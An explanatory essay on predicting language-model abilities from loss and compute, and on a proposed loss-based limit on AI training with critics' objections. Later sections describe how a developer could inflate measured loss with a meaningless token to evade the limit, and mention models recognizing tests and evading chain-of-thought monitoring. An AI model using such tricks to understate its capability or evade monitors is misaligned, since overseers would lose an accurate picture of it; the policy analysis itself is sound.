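*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The loss falls predictably if a developer increases all three in the right proportions, but too little of any one limits the result. A company can therefore estimate the final loss of an expensive training run before paying for it, which makes the investment less risky.

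According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company used smaller training runs to accurately forecast the model's final loss on internal code. None of those runs used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Such a forecast assumes that the compute and the training method are known. Forecasting the loss on a future date is much harder, because it also requires guessing how much compute companies will buy and what their researchers will invent. According to the trend Cotra and Denain fitted for METR, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 nats in the nine months after February 2026. At the earlier rate, the same fall would have taken more than five years.

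### Abilities that surprised their developers

Branwen said in 2020 that he knew of no one who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively. Two years later, Ganguli and colleagues collected three cases in which a score rose suddenly with model size while the loss fell smoothly.

| Test | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
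| MMLU (Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

Suppose a forecaster had seen only the smaller GPT-3 models and took their addition scores as 1 percent at 6 billion parameters and 8 percent at 13 billion. Extending a straight line through these scores against the logarithm of model size gives 32 percent for the largest model. Extending a line through the log-odds of the scores instead gives 99 percent. Both methods are reasonable, but the largest model scored 80 percent, so the first forecast is 48 points too low and the second 19 points too high. All-or-nothing scoring may explain much of the jump, but knowing that wouldn't have helped the forecaster choose between the two lines.

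Ganguli and colleagues compare performance on a single task to a single day's weather, which is harder to predict than a season's average. In a footnote, they also say it is "perhaps likely" that important abilities will emerge as the loss approaches the entropy floor. This is close to the value claim, but they offer no evidence for it.

Some abilities go unnoticed because nobody has tested for them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs would get it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. Nobody could have foreseen this from a forecast of test scores, since no test covered it.

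OpenAI had more success predicting GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It fitted a power law to the results of smaller models and extrapolated to GPT-4, which used at least a thousand times as much compute. But OpenAI could do this only for problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI also noted that performance on an individual problem could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*.

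### Predicting scores directly from compute

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, tested whether developers can forecast scores without using the loss at all. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They then fitted a simple formula to each of 12 benchmarks:

−ln Q = A/C^α.

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. C is training compute, and A and α are constants that differ by benchmark. The formula assumes that a model with unlimited compute would get every question right.

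This single smooth formula can describe a slow start, a steep rise and a flat top. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of the score, Q.

| Compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 75% |

The law is the same in every row, but a developer with a 100-question test would almost certainly see a zero in the first row and might see one in the second. Scores this low are too noisy to fit, so Krajewski and colleagues left out models that scored within 5 points of the score expected from guessing.

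They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13 percent of the score because the models still solved few of the problems.

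These results are good, but they cover only a small range. Under the Chinchilla fit, using 6.7 times the compute removes only about a quarter of the reducible loss. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-stage method, which uses compute to forecast a measure of prediction error and then converts that into a score. In their comparison, its score forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the conversion formula, while the direct method's were off by 1.5. Prediction error tracked the scores closely, but mistakes in forecasting it carried over into the score forecasts. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, scores changed by 1.4 to 3.8 points for each 0.01 bits of loss, so a forecast that misses the loss by 0.01 bits will miss the score by about that many points, even if the conversion is perfect.

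The direct formula also has a consequence for the rate claim. If the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −a, then

−ln Q = k × (reducible loss)^(α/a),

where k is another constant. If α is no larger than a, the score gained per nat keeps growing all the way to the entropy floor, as the rate claim requires. If α is larger than a, the gain per nat peaks and then shrinks toward zero. The rate claim can therefore be true for one benchmark and false for another, even when both follow the same kind of law.

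### Which tasks resist forecasting

A less encouraging result comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and asked whether scores followed a simple, predictable trend as the loss fell. Only 18 of the 46, or 39 percent, did. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- *Inverse*: scores get worse as the loss falls.
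- *Nonmonotonic*: scores change direction along the way.
- *Noisy*: scores improve, but vary too much for a reliable fit.
- *Trendless*: scores show no clear relationship with the loss.
- *Breakthrough*: scores stay flat and then rise sharply.

Breakthrough tasks matter most for the question of whether the loss gives warning of new abilities, because small models' results on them look the same as results on a task that models will never learn.

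Lourie and colleagues' 39 percent is the share of tasks that had a simple trend against loss. Krajewski and colleagues measured how far their predictions from compute missed, so the 39 percent is not a success rate for forecasts like theirs. Krajewski's group also used one training recipe and 12 popular benchmarks, and left out scores near the level of random guessing, where breakthroughs begin. It is quite possible that forecasts work well on tasks that models have started to learn while most tasks in a broader collection are irregular.

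The same task can also show different trends in different experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, possibly because the studies used different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models had such similar losses. The trend was clearer in a study whose models had a wider range of losses.

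The text used to measure loss can change which models score better at a given loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher when the team measured loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it measured loss on computer code. A warning level that one company sets by measuring loss on its own code may therefore not apply to another company's model trained on a different mixture, even if both companies measure loss on the same text.

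Training data also determines which abilities can be forecast. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, and scores on only 8 of the 12 benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance. Those experiments did not show how well models trained with the same compute on a better data mixture would score.

Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome these difficulties, as they did for neural network training, which was once notoriously unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that choosing the right measure removes only some of the irregularity.

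### Pachocki's forecast

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast of further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects current methods of checking models' alignment to work less well and models to recognize more often when they are being tested. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

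How soon models reach that range depends on which past rate continues. The table starts from OpenAI's unreleased internal model, which had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026.

| Yearly fall in loss | Time to 0.70 | Time to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (METR's fit since February 2026) | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 0.066 (from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra) | 6 months | 9 months |
| 0.022 (METR's fit for 2022 to early 2026) | 17 months | 28 months |

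Pachocki's forecast is hard to test because it specifies a loss but no ability. Models were improving quickly anyway, so some impressive result is likely to appear in that range, and any such result will seem to confirm the forecast. He also bases the forecast on recent progress, in which new mathematics appeared at a loss of about 0.76, but one case gives little idea of how often new abilities appear as loss falls. A testable version would list tasks that current models fail and the scores expected at a loss of 0.70.

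Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear where on it. This is partly unfair, because OpenAI had kept most of the losses secret, so outsiders could not have tied predictions to them. But the criticism also holds for public curves. Researchers found the loss thresholds for MMLU and school mathematics by looking back at models they had already trained, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score on a known coding test, not the arrival of a new kind of ability.

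OpenAI's staff seem to have found the link between loss and capability puzzling. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes a speaker who says that test loss is predictable but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

A forecast can still be useful if it doesn't name the ability that will appear. If people expect surprises in a certain range of loss, they can test more broadly before models reach it. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge arguments that they are safe, by the time anyone first uses them.

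### Limits based on the loss

Pachocki's proposal of common limits goes further, because developers would have to stop at each limit until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model by reading its written reasoning. Once developers reached the milestone, they would set the next limit.

A developer who stops at the limit can avoid most of the surprises without knowing which abilities will appear, as long as dangerous new abilities rarely appear without a fall in loss. Pachocki relies on this assumption when he calls progress on compression the main way that surprising abilities emerge.

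OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30, 2026. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

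Kaplan welcomed the effort but raised three objections, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026). One is that loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, as the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 showed. This objection is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Ivanov estimated that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, but added that this would be better than nothing and might even be the right amount of slowdown.

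Kaplan also objects that companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one but can still be arbitrarily capable.

A company could use a subtler trick by training its model to give 5 percent of its probability at every position to a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. Every other probability would shrink by 5 percent, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats. A model with a true loss of 0.681, at the bottom of Pachocki's range, would then have a measured loss of 0.732, the same as OpenAI's November internal model. The company could block the meaningless token before using the model and recover the original predictions.

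An inspector with access to the model could catch that trick, but would have trouble telling a deliberate change in training data from an ordinary one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection as Kaplan. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he agrees that a company could game this one fairly easily if it tried.

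A shared limit on loss per token would cause a problem even if companies were honest. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this is not hard.

Kaplan's remaining objection concerns safety. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. This evidence makes the danger more than hypothetical, but it doesn't show how much a limit would increase that danger. Even without a limit, companies have strong reasons to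 expand reinforcement learning.

Kaplan suggests tracking three other measures alongside the loss: a model's overall ability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these could be combined with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under that proposal, for a period after training a new model, companies would not develop stronger AI using internal models that could advance the frontier. Measuring the ability to evade monitoring seems especially useful because it bears directly on the milestone Pachocki wants developers to reach.

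### How much warning to expect

The amount of warning depends on how often developers train and test intermediate models. In the invented square-root example, the score rises from 1 to 32 percent over a hundredfold increase in compute. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, that increase takes about a year and a half. A developer who tests models along the way will see the ability developing, but someone who sees only releases that differ 70-fold in compute could see the score jump from 1 to 28 percent from one release to the next.

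A developer can also save copies of a model during the training run and test them. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, so testing them could give a few weeks or months of warning even when forecasts from smaller models fail. Some of the new ability may still appear only after reinforcement learning.

The public gets a warning later than the developer does, if at all. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about three months after it had an internal model with almost the same loss, and in the meantime outsiders could have learned about that model's abilities only if Anthropic had told them.

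A limit on loss could lengthen the warning or shorten it. While models are held at the limit, researchers have time to study them and look for abilities that nobody has tested. But Lorica notes that companies could use the same time to find better ways to train. Once the limit was relaxed, they could apply all of these improvements in a single run, and loss could fall further than in any previous step.
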